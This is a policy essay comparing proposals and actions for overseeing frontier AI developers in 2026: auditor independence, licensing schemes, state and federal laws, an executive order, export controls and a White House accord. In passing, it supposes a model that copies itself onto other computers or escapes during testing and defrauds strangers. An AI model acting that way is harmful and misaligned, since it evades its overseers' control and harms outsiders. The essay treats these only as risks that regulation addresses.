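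California doesn't yet require developers to buy an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, and a companion law, SB 813, only offers auditors a voluntary higher credential. That may change if the legislature passes the experts' recommendations that the governor released on 18 November, which would make independent testing compulsory, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. The experts also recommend that the state license verification organisations and revoke the licence of any that lacks independence or technical skill, according to CalMatters.

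### Staying on good terms with the companies

An AI evaluator usually needs a company's permission, and often its money, to examine its unreleased models. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to keep good relationships with the companies.

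This is testimony, and nobody has measured how often evaluators soften a finding. But Saurous had little to gain by admitting it, and other industries have had the same incentive. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers could choose the agency that would give them the best rating. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to let evaluators decide what to publish and to give several groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff.

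An auditor whose licence the state can revoke has a reason not to be too lenient, but the audited company still chooses its next auditor. California's experts therefore suggested that the state consider assigning auditors itself. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

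There is good evidence for this kind of reform from Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in 2013 on an experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. An inspector can check a reading by measuring the chimney again with the same instrument, but it would be harder to tell whether an AI evaluator had honestly missed a danger or had chosen not to look for it.

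The state would also need enough auditors to assign. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access as its employees. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

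The companies are hiring from the same small group of experts. Hashim compares this to the revolving door between regulators and the industries they regulate, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical professor. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. Legislators dropped that rule, so an auditor can join a company right after auditing it. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to please the company, even when the state assigns the audit and pays her fee.

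## Licence-like bargains proposed for AI developers

Even an honest auditor needs rules to check a company against, and someone has to write them and decide what a company gets for following them. Since 2023, campaigners, scholars and AI companies have proposed licence-like bargains, in which a developer accepts duties or outside checks in return for permission, legal protection or access. These proposals can be compared by what the developer and the state each give, who checks compliance, and what happens if the developer breaks the terms.

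### The calls for licensing in 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and withdraw the licence from any company that ignored safety standards. He also wanted independent audits, and tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers. Senator Dick Durbin said he couldn't recall large companies ever pleading to be regulated. Doctors had asked for regulation in the nineteenth century, with some success.

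Two months later Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, made the case in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that new abilities soon spread to other people. If so, suing the developer after the harm is done is a poor remedy. They proposed safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that officials could see what companies were building. They considered licensing as one way to enforce the standards, but thought that only the riskiest activities would justify it and that it might be excessive for the models of the time.

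Under these proposals, the state would let developers operate if they met safety standards. Nobody offered them protection from lawsuits or other laws. Altman was enthusiastic at first, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous.

### ControlAI's three licences

ControlAI, a London campaign group that believes advanced AI could cause human extinction, has put forward one of the strictest licensing schemes. Its *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes that governments turn their AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

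A company would need a training licence to use more than 10^25 computing operations to train a model, and would have to show how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down. A data centre that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, and its owner would have to track the hardware and identify customers. A company that builds a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which it would get automatically if the product didn't make the model significantly more capable.

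The data-centre threshold is low. About 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips, released in 2022, can reach it. A centre of that size would need more than three years at full speed to train a model at the first threshold. A low threshold makes it harder to evade the rules by splitting the work among small centres, but it would also cover many universities and ordinary businesses.

ControlAI would also ban some systems, including any that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and any that improve other AI systems. A regulator could take away an offender's licences, delete its systems and seek criminal penalties. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI is already automating some of the research that produces new AI. Read literally, the second ban would therefore stop work that is now routine. ControlAI may well intend this, but a regulator would still have to decide whether a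 program that finds bugs in training code counts as improving another system.

The developer gets only permission in return. ControlAI doesn't need to offer more, because refusing the terms would be illegal.

### Ball's opt-in certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes making the checks voluntary and rewarding companies that accept them. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish safety and security standards, certify the developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year.

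A certified developer would receive a safe harbour, which is protection from specified legal liability for firms that meet set requirements. The safe harbour would cover tort claims, meaning lawsuits for compensation, when somebody else misuses a model and causes harm. A developer would lose the protection if it broke the standards and the private body revoked its certificate. It would have no protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escapes during testing and defrauds strangers.

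Ball mainly argues that other basic technologies already have this protection. Victims of telephone fraud, for example, can't sue the phone company. He thinks AI developers need the protection even more, because people can misuse intelligence in so many ways that a court could call almost any harm foreseeable. Without a safe harbour, judges and juries without expertise in AI would write the first safety standards, and victims would sue whichever company had the most money. He adds that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85 per cent under the federal vaccine injury scheme.

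The telephone comparison is weaker than it looks, because a phone company has to carry calls without listening to them, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse some requests and can watch for people who keep making them. Ball himself includes such monitoring among the safeguards he wants developers to adopt.

Another problem with the vaccine comparison is that the vaccine scheme limits lawsuits but pays injured people from a tax on each dose. Ball's outline has no such fund, though a legislature could add one. Suppose a criminal abroad uses a certified developer's model to shut down a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $30 million that it will never recover from him. Today the hospital could sue the developer and try to prove carelessness. Under Ball's scheme it would have to prove something much worse than carelessness or bear the loss itself.

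Ball's scheme also depends on developers continuing to fear lawsuits. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that someone's misuse of its model will lead to a $1 billion judgment against it. Protection is then worth about $20 million a year, and the developer will pay $5 million to be certified. If its lawyers think the chance is only 0.2 per cent, the protection is worth $2 million and the developer will probably stay out, unless its customers want to see a certificate, as Ball expects some will.

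Developers could choose their certifier, so they might all choose the most lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. This should work while there are many certifiers. If most of the industry used the same one, the commission might hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits at once. Regulators have been similarly wary of destroying a large accounting firm since Arthur Andersen's collapse left only four.

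### What was left of the idea in California

California's SB 813 began with much the same bargain. An early version in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names the bill's official source as Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his proposal.

That protection is not in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of independent verification organisations, which are private bodies recognised by the state that assess AI developers or models against safety standards. Hiring one is voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

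The developer could therefore tell the jury in the hospital's lawsuit that a recognised organisation had audited its model, and the jury could decide how much weight to give this. A court might well have allowed such evidence anyway. The audit could also hurt the developer, because the hospital's lawyers would ask to see what the auditors found. A company with doubts about its own safety practices might reasonably prefer not to be audited.

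The state has until January 2028 to write the criteria for recognising these organisations, with advice from groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. It must also decide how to suspend an organisation that misrepresents its work or has a conflict of interest. An earlier draft would have created a special commission for this, but the signed law gives the job to an existing state agency. The office of Sen. McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a voluntary framework. California kept the private checkers Ball proposed but dropped the reward meant to make developers use them.

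### State duties without a licence

Other state laws require more of developers and offer them even less in return. Nolan (2025) reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* that California's SB 53, the 2025 law that protects whistleblowers, also makes large AI companies disclose their safety protocols. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

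New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties but generally allows only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with the state from November 2026. As with Friedman's taxi drivers, the state records who they are without judging their competence. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban.

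Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. That July, Lehane (2026) wrote on behalf of OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the three states were moving the country towards a common baseline. The states do share a general approach, in which companies publish their safety plans and answer to the state if they don't follow them. But details such as the deadlines for reporting incidents still differ.

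Developers don't need approval from any of the three states before releasing a model. A developer that breaks SB 53 faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but can keep its model on the market. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The penalty may still matter to a company that fears bad publicity, but it's a much smaller threat than losing a licence.

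These laws are not really bargains, since the companies receive no privilege in return. Some companies supported them anyway. Most of the leading developers already published safety frameworks, so the laws added little to their burden and put the same duties on competitors that had not published any.

### The federal blueprints

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) sets out terms for a federal law that would keep the main state duties and add yearly independent audits and better security for unreleased models. The law would also give a formal role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. Once CAISI had enough staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before release.

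CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop the release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and its own response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that borrows OpenAI's title, argues that "mandatory" becomes closer to "advisory" under OpenAI's proposal. The deadline worries her most. Suppose CAISI has 30 days for each model and can test two at a time. If five companies submit models in the same month, three may reach the public untested. The check would be weakest when the most new models arrive. OpenAI has a fair reason for wanting a deadline, since an agency without one could block a model simply by being slow. Khan suggests a limited extension, which would address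 most of that worry without releasing the model automatically.

Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would give the government more power. It would cover companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. They would report on these risks at least every six months, and an outside evaluator would publish a review of each company's latest report. Fines would rise with a company's global revenue.

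Anthropic also wants "a way to block or deter" dangerous releases, and it lists several options rather than one plan. A government agency could act if a company skipped a required report, used an unqualified evaluator, or gave the evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency might fine the company, stop it from releasing further models, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

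Anthropic suggests that, to prevent abuse, the agency might have to go to court before blocking a release and might not be allowed to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second limit, blocking a release would depend heavily on an evaluator's willingness to call the model dangerous, and evaluators may be reluctant to do so for the reasons already discussed. Anthropic also says that the agency should treat all developers alike. Anthropic has been in a dispute with the Pentagon, so it has an obvious interest in that rule, though its competitors would benefit too.

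Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group in Washington, answered in August with a plan that relies more on officials. Under ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a federal regulator would set minimum standards for every large developer's safety framework, and could raise but never lower the level of safety those standards require. Government examiners would do all the checking at first. Private verifiers could take on some of it later, if enough good ones existed, but the government would always keep a share. The plan would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

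ARI proposes letting senior officials stop the development, internal use or release of a model in an emergency. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To get an extension, the government would need substantial evidence that severe harm had begun or was imminent. ARI complains that the Trump administration is already holding back models on unspecified criteria, and wants written rules instead.

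Suppose an evaluator finds that a new model, even with its safeguards, could give real help to someone trying to make a dangerous virus. OpenAI's plan would require the company to publish the finding, but would then allow it to release the model. Anthropic's plan would give the agency grounds to act, probably through a court. ARI's plan would let officials stop the release that day and justify the decision to a judge afterwards. ControlAI's plan would let the regulator take away the company's licence.

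None of the three federal plans is a licence in the strict sense, because a developer would not need official approval. They are closer to American merger law, under which companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, during which officials can decide to sue. OpenAI's plan would adopt the notice and the wait without the power to sue. Anthropic's court option includes a lawsuit, but its plan doesn't clearly require a company to wait before releasing a model.

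### Which law applies

In return for these duties, OpenAI asks Congress to override (or "preempt") state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks once a full federal framework is in place. A company that sells the same model in fifty states would then follow one set of safety rules. OpenAI also wants legal certainty that developers may share safety information with one another, which competition law might otherwise discourage. It doesn't ask for general protection from lawsuits, and says the law should not provide "blanket safe harbors".

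Anthropic would accept federal preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and only for the tasks that Congress had expressly taken over. ARI would leave state laws in place but excuse a company from a state rule if it met a federal rule on the same conduct that was at least as protective. Both say that following the federal rules should not give a developer immunity in court.

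Incident reporting illustrates these differences. Suppose Congress gives developers 15 days to report an incident, as California does, while New York still requires a report within 72 hours. Under OpenAI's plan, New York's deadline would no longer apply. Under Anthropic's, it would cease to apply only if a sufficiently strong federal law expressly took over incident reporting. Under ARI's, developers would still have to meet New York's deadline, because 15 days is less protective.

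Preemption could also come too early. Khan points out that Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI will need years to develop its tests and train assessors. In the meantime, the state duties would be gone and the federal ones would barely work. OpenAI says preemption should come with a comprehensive framework in place, which might prevent this gap if Congress took that to mean a framework that already works. Congress could make sure there is no gap by keeping state laws in force until CAISI had evaluated a certain number of models.

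### The terms side by side

| Proposal or law | Developer gives | State gives | Who checks | On breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Risk plans, shutdown procedures, no banned capabilities | Permission to train models, run large data centres or build products | A national regulator | Loss of licence, deletion of systems, criminal penalties |
| Ball | Compliance with a certifier's standards, yearly audits | Protection from tort claims over misuse by others | Private bodies licensed by the state | Loss of protection |
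| SB 813 | Nothing, unless it chooses an audit | A court may consider the audit | Private bodies recognised by the state | No penalty for the developer; the verifier can lose its status |
| SB 53 and similar state laws | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | No special permission or protection | State officials | Civil penalties |
| OpenAI | Federal evaluation before release, yearly audits, incident reports | Federal law in place of state frontier safety laws | CAISI and private auditors | Penalties for breaking the rules, but CAISI can't block a release |
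| Anthropic | Tests, risk reports, outside evaluation, security | Narrow preemption, if the federal law is strong | Outside evaluators and a federal agency | Fines, and possibly limits on releases |
| ARI | A framework that meets federal standards, regular examinations | Relief from equivalent or weaker state rules | Federal examiners, perhaps with private verifiers later | Penalties, and emergency halts |

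Ball offers developers the most legal protection, and California removed that part. This may be because voters can easily picture who would lose by it, such as a hospital that isn't allowed to sue. Few voters will notice that a state has lost its own deadline for incident reports.

### Legal licence and social licence

A company can have every legal permission it needs and still face so much opposition that it can't operate. Mining executives began to speak of a "social licence" in the 1990s, after local protests had stopped or delayed mines that governments had approved. No authority issues a social licence, and a company that loses it can't appeal. The idea is close to what Hughes meant by a mandate.

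In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that AI companies are losing public acceptance. He points to growing opposition to data centres and widespread doubt that most people will gain from AI. He also objects that a few private companies write their models' "constitutions", the documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow.

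Frazier proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. They would choose three constitutions from drafts by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. CAISI would analyse the drafts and could recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Any company could ignore the council, but only models trained on one of its three constitutions would qualify for federal contracts.

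This would itself be a licence-like bargain, with access to government business as the reward. It would give ordinary people some say over how models behave, which none of the other proposals does directly. It is much less certain that it would produce a social licence. People who object to a data centre because it may raise their electricity bills are unlikely to change their minds because 100 other people approved a document about a chatbot's values. Frazier recognises that public consultation can become a token exercise, and his council would at least make binding choices about what the government buys.

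### Whether the largest companies gain

When Anthropic published its framework, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable, since established plumbers and dentists have often supported rules that kept others out. Khan makes a similar point about OpenAI's plan, under which start-ups must take on the burden of audits and evaluations when they reach the frontier.

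If compliance cost every covered company $20 million a year, it would take 0.2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year on AI, and 2 per cent of the budget of a newcomer that spends $1 billion. A newcomer that had already raised $1 billion would probably pay it, and most smaller companies would pay nothing under Anthropic's thresholds. Computing power is a much larger barrier to entry. The objection that compliance costs keep out newcomers is stronger against ControlAI's plan, which has no exemption based on revenue or spending.

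Large companies could gain more by influencing the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with developers on measures of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Khan warns that whoever defines such a measure also decides what counts as dangerous. Officials have to consult the companies, which have much of the expertise. But officials can publish their methods, have independent researchers check them, and keep the final decision, as Khan recommends. ARI's plan also leaves the final decision to the regulator.

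### Rules without settled tests

Several of these plans require tests that nobody has yet agreed on. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure recursive self-improvement or the risk of losing control of a model. Even agreeing on a definition can take years. Four years after Congress passed a 2022 law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, officials still had not settled which incidents counted.

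The proposals differ in how they deal with the lack of an agreed test. Ball would let several certifiers try different methods and see which worked. ARI would start from the best current practice and revise the standards on a regular cycle. Anthropic would begin by asking outside evaluators for a reasoned opinion, which doesn't require such a test, and would add stronger powers as the field matured.

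These are good answers for duties to test and report, but they are less convincing for a power to stop a release, because an unreliable test could keep a useful model off the market or let a dangerous one through. But a developer making the decision itself has to rely on the same tests, and it also has a product to sell. Poor tests are therefore a weak reason to leave the decision with the developer, though they are a reason to distrust a pass from anyone.

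### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it on their own computers. Ball acknowledges that users can often remove such a model's safeguards with little computing power, and that its developer usually can't see what they do with it. Khan points out that a duty to report incidents means little here, since the developer may never hear about them.

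Most of the penalties in these plans also assume that the developer still controls the model. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded to a million laptops. ControlAI's compute licence would cover large data centres but not laptops. The check before release therefore matters much more for an open model than for a closed one, but under OpenAI's plan the evaluator couldn't block the release.

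Strict rules for open models also have drawbacks, because researchers use these models to study how AI works and small companies use them to avoid depending on a large supplier. Ball thought in 2025 that the benefits of open models probably outweighed the added risks, though he said this might change as the models improved. He would let open models have their own certifier with suitable standards. He also argued that lawsuits would be especially hard on the developers of open models, because a court could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer.

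No American law can make a developer in another country ask permission before publishing a model. OpenAI proposes barring federal agencies from using models that have not gone through a recognised evaluation, which would protect only the agencies. Anthropic also proposes public spending on defences that work whoever made the model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing the software that hospitals and power grids depend on. The hospital in the earlier example would be safer with repaired software than with a right to sue, particularly if the criminal had used a free model from abroad.

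## Terms set without a statute

Congress had enacted none of the federal blueprints by June 2026, when the government cut off public access to two of Anthropic's models. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back one of its models. Officials and companies have since agreed on some terms in public and others in private. Four tests help show which of these arrangements are bargains.

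Consent means that each side could have refused without suffering some unrelated penalty. Published terms let outsiders see what each side has to do. Duties on both sides distinguish an exchange from a gift or an order. A remedy for breach lets the injured side seek redress, for example in court. The sale of a house normally meets all four conditions. The professional bargain usually lacks a remedy, since doctors can rarely win damages when a legislature changes the terms.

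### An order that disclaims licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some administration officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI". A company may not sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so such oversight would have been a product licence.

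President Donald Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts had asked developers to give the government 90 days of early access to their models. The version Trump signed on 2 June asked for 30 days (Washington Technology, 2026, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*). Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow their releases (EDUCAUSE, *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*). The companies thus seem to have obtained better terms before the order was signed.

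Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The test would include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model, and help choose those partners. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to public release, so the public might wait longer.

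Early access is meant to let defenders repair software before attackers can use the model. Suppose a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in programs that hospitals use, and the programs' makers can repair 20 a day. They will have repaired 600 after 30 days and all 1,000 after 50, so the last 40 days of a 90-day period would delay the model needlessly. If they can repair only 10 a day, 100 flaws will still be open after 90 days. A single maximum for every model will therefore often be too long or too short, though a fixed limit does protect developers from an agency that keeps asking for another month.

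Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Under section 5(c), the order gives nobody a right enforceable against the government. The framework is supposed to protect developers' trade secrets, for example, but a developer whose secrets leaked couldn't sue under the order. It would have to rely on a separate confidentiality agreement or some other law.

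### Export controls and a limited preview

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's new models, and the public lost access to both. Export controls normally restrict what a company may send abroad or share with foreign nationals at home. A company that offers a model online can't easily check every user's nationality, which is probably why Americans lost access too.

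On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government. The company said the government had requested this. Sam Altman called it "bad news" and wrote that OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company "the green light" for a broad release.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, covers both episodes. In it, Adam Conner, the left-leaning think tank's head of technology policy, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. Outsiders cannot be sure of OpenAI's motives, and it may have shared the government's worries about hacking. But it had just watched a competitor lose two products, which would have made the government's request hard to refuse. Although no law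 compelled OpenAI to agree, it is doubtful that it consented freely, as a bargain requires.

Officials also treated the two companies differently. OpenAI waited twelve days before a broad launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw models that people were already using. The models may have posed different risks, or OpenAI may have benefited from showing officials its plans before the launch. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the difference came from the models or the companies.

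### The framework nobody has published

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the order called for, but declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In September a group of organisations made the same request in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needs to read the framework while it writes its own rules for frontier AI.

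The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to see it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute has tested American models before their release.

The administration has good reason to keep the hacking test itself classified. A published test would show attackers which abilities worry the government most, and developers could train their models to do well on it without making them safer. But medical licensing exams also keep their questions secret, and candidates know who marks them, what score they need and how to appeal. The administration could publish the same kind of information about its framework while keeping the test classified.

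### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system, but that the steps together did. The government now decides what standard a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the public may have it, and Congress has never explicitly authorised any of this. He calls the controls on Anthropic an implicit threat against every later model and thinks they flatly contradict the promise in section 3(c).

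The text is against him on that last point. Section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) leaves agencies' existing legal powers as they were. The Commerce Department already had such a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it require a licence before a company exports technology that affects national security, and exempts most of its decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review. A government lawyer could therefore say that the order created no licence and that the export licence already existed.

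The rest of the defence is fairly strong too. The harm from a model that can hack may fall on outsiders, as in Friedman's example of an epidemic. Once criminals have used a model for a month, withdrawing it does not undo the damage. Congress had passed no law for this situation and was unlikely to pass one within weeks. The government also allowed the release of GPT-5.6 after twelve days, a delay that is hard to describe as crippling to the industry. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

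The defence is weakest for restrictions on Americans rather than on exports. Congress gave the Commerce Department power over what leaves the country or reaches foreign nationals. If officials used that power mainly to stop Americans from using a model, they exceeded what Congress had authorised.

The request to OpenAI raises another legal problem. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that officials may try to persuade a private company but may not use threats to suppress speech they dislike. The NRA had accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it as a client. If courts treat a model's text as protected speech, which they have yet to decide, a developer might bring a similar claim. It would have to prove that the request carried a threat and that the government wanted to suppress speech rather than prevent hacking. Few developers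 are likely to sue, because the same officials would review their next model.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, which in practice needed the government's permission. The evidence for a lasting system is weaker. It consists of two companies' experience over a few weeks and a framework that hardly anyone has read. Developers have had some of the burdens of a licence without its usual protections. Of the safeguards that Mark and Scher recommend for licensing AI, only a prompt decision was visible in OpenAI's case. Nobody published clear standards for approval or explained how a developer could challenge a refusal in court.

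Conner's main fear is favouritism. He imagines an administration that lets the Republican National Committee try a new model before an election and keeps it from the Democrats, or that delays one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. He doesn't claim that either has happened, only that either could happen in secret.

Yet he would let Congress give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, provided that officials had to disclose any use of the power and courts could review it. He also suggests that Congress might be able to override the president's decision. He and the defenders of the June controls therefore agree that somebody should be able to stop a dangerous release, but they disagree about whether the public should be able to see the reasons.

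### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, this time in front of cameras. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

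Each signatory promised "four layers of controls and audits", as quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. Internal controls would monitor what the company's models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. These controls would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other computer systems. An internal team would check that the controls worked, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" would also check them. An independent committee of the board would receive all reports and see that the company fixed any problems.

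This structure is sensible, and large banks have something similar. But all the reports go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires a company to show an audit to the government or the public. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also notes that the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Each company can apparently choose and pay its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

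The signatories also promised to meet regularly and agree on standards. Competitors who agree on how to run their businesses can break competition law, and a president's signature does not exempt them. Agreeing to delay their products together would be much riskier legally than agreeing to isolate dangerous tests, which would probably be safe.

The government promised nothing in the text, which offers no permission to release models, protection from lawsuits or relief from state laws. Instead, the companies seem to have received the government's willingness to let them police themselves, at least for now. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the deal as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes this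 as a welcome path towards a standard of self-regulation, though one that leaves other questions open.

That makes the accord the closest of these arrangements to a professional bargain, with autonomy in return for self-policing. Unlike such a bargain, it gives nobody an exclusive right, since a company that didn't sign may build the same models. The state's side of the exchange is also unwritten, so people can disagree about what it is. Basu reports that Sacks treated the accord as a finished job, while Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The text fits Amodei's view slightly better, since it says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", a passage also quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

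Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, but the Federal Trade Commission might bring a deception claim against a company that told customers about an audit it had never commissioned.

On 3 December, officials met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team and hire an outside auditor. By 31 January 2027, it would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" and would "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

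The companies also agreed to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for the technical controls by the end of December, according to the longer quotation in the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026). In September they had promised to put robust controls in place. The December deadline is for announcing a plan, which is useful but easier to meet. The dates also allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has any standards to audit. A good auditor could help write the standards during that month, but would then be checking its own work.

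### Bargaining through a contract

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over the terms of a contract. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Early in 2026 the department asked to use the company's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control.

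On 27 February, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for an agreement, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk". The laws behind that label mainly address the risk that an enemy could sabotage equipment the government buys. Within about a day, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply AI for classified systems.

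The Pentagon had a serious argument that elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for how the country fights. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (June 2026) describes a chain of command running from the American people through the president to the soldier, with commanders accountable at every level. A general would reasonably worry about software whose maker might object in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that its models weren't reliable enough to control weapons by themselves, and that a seller may decide what it sells.

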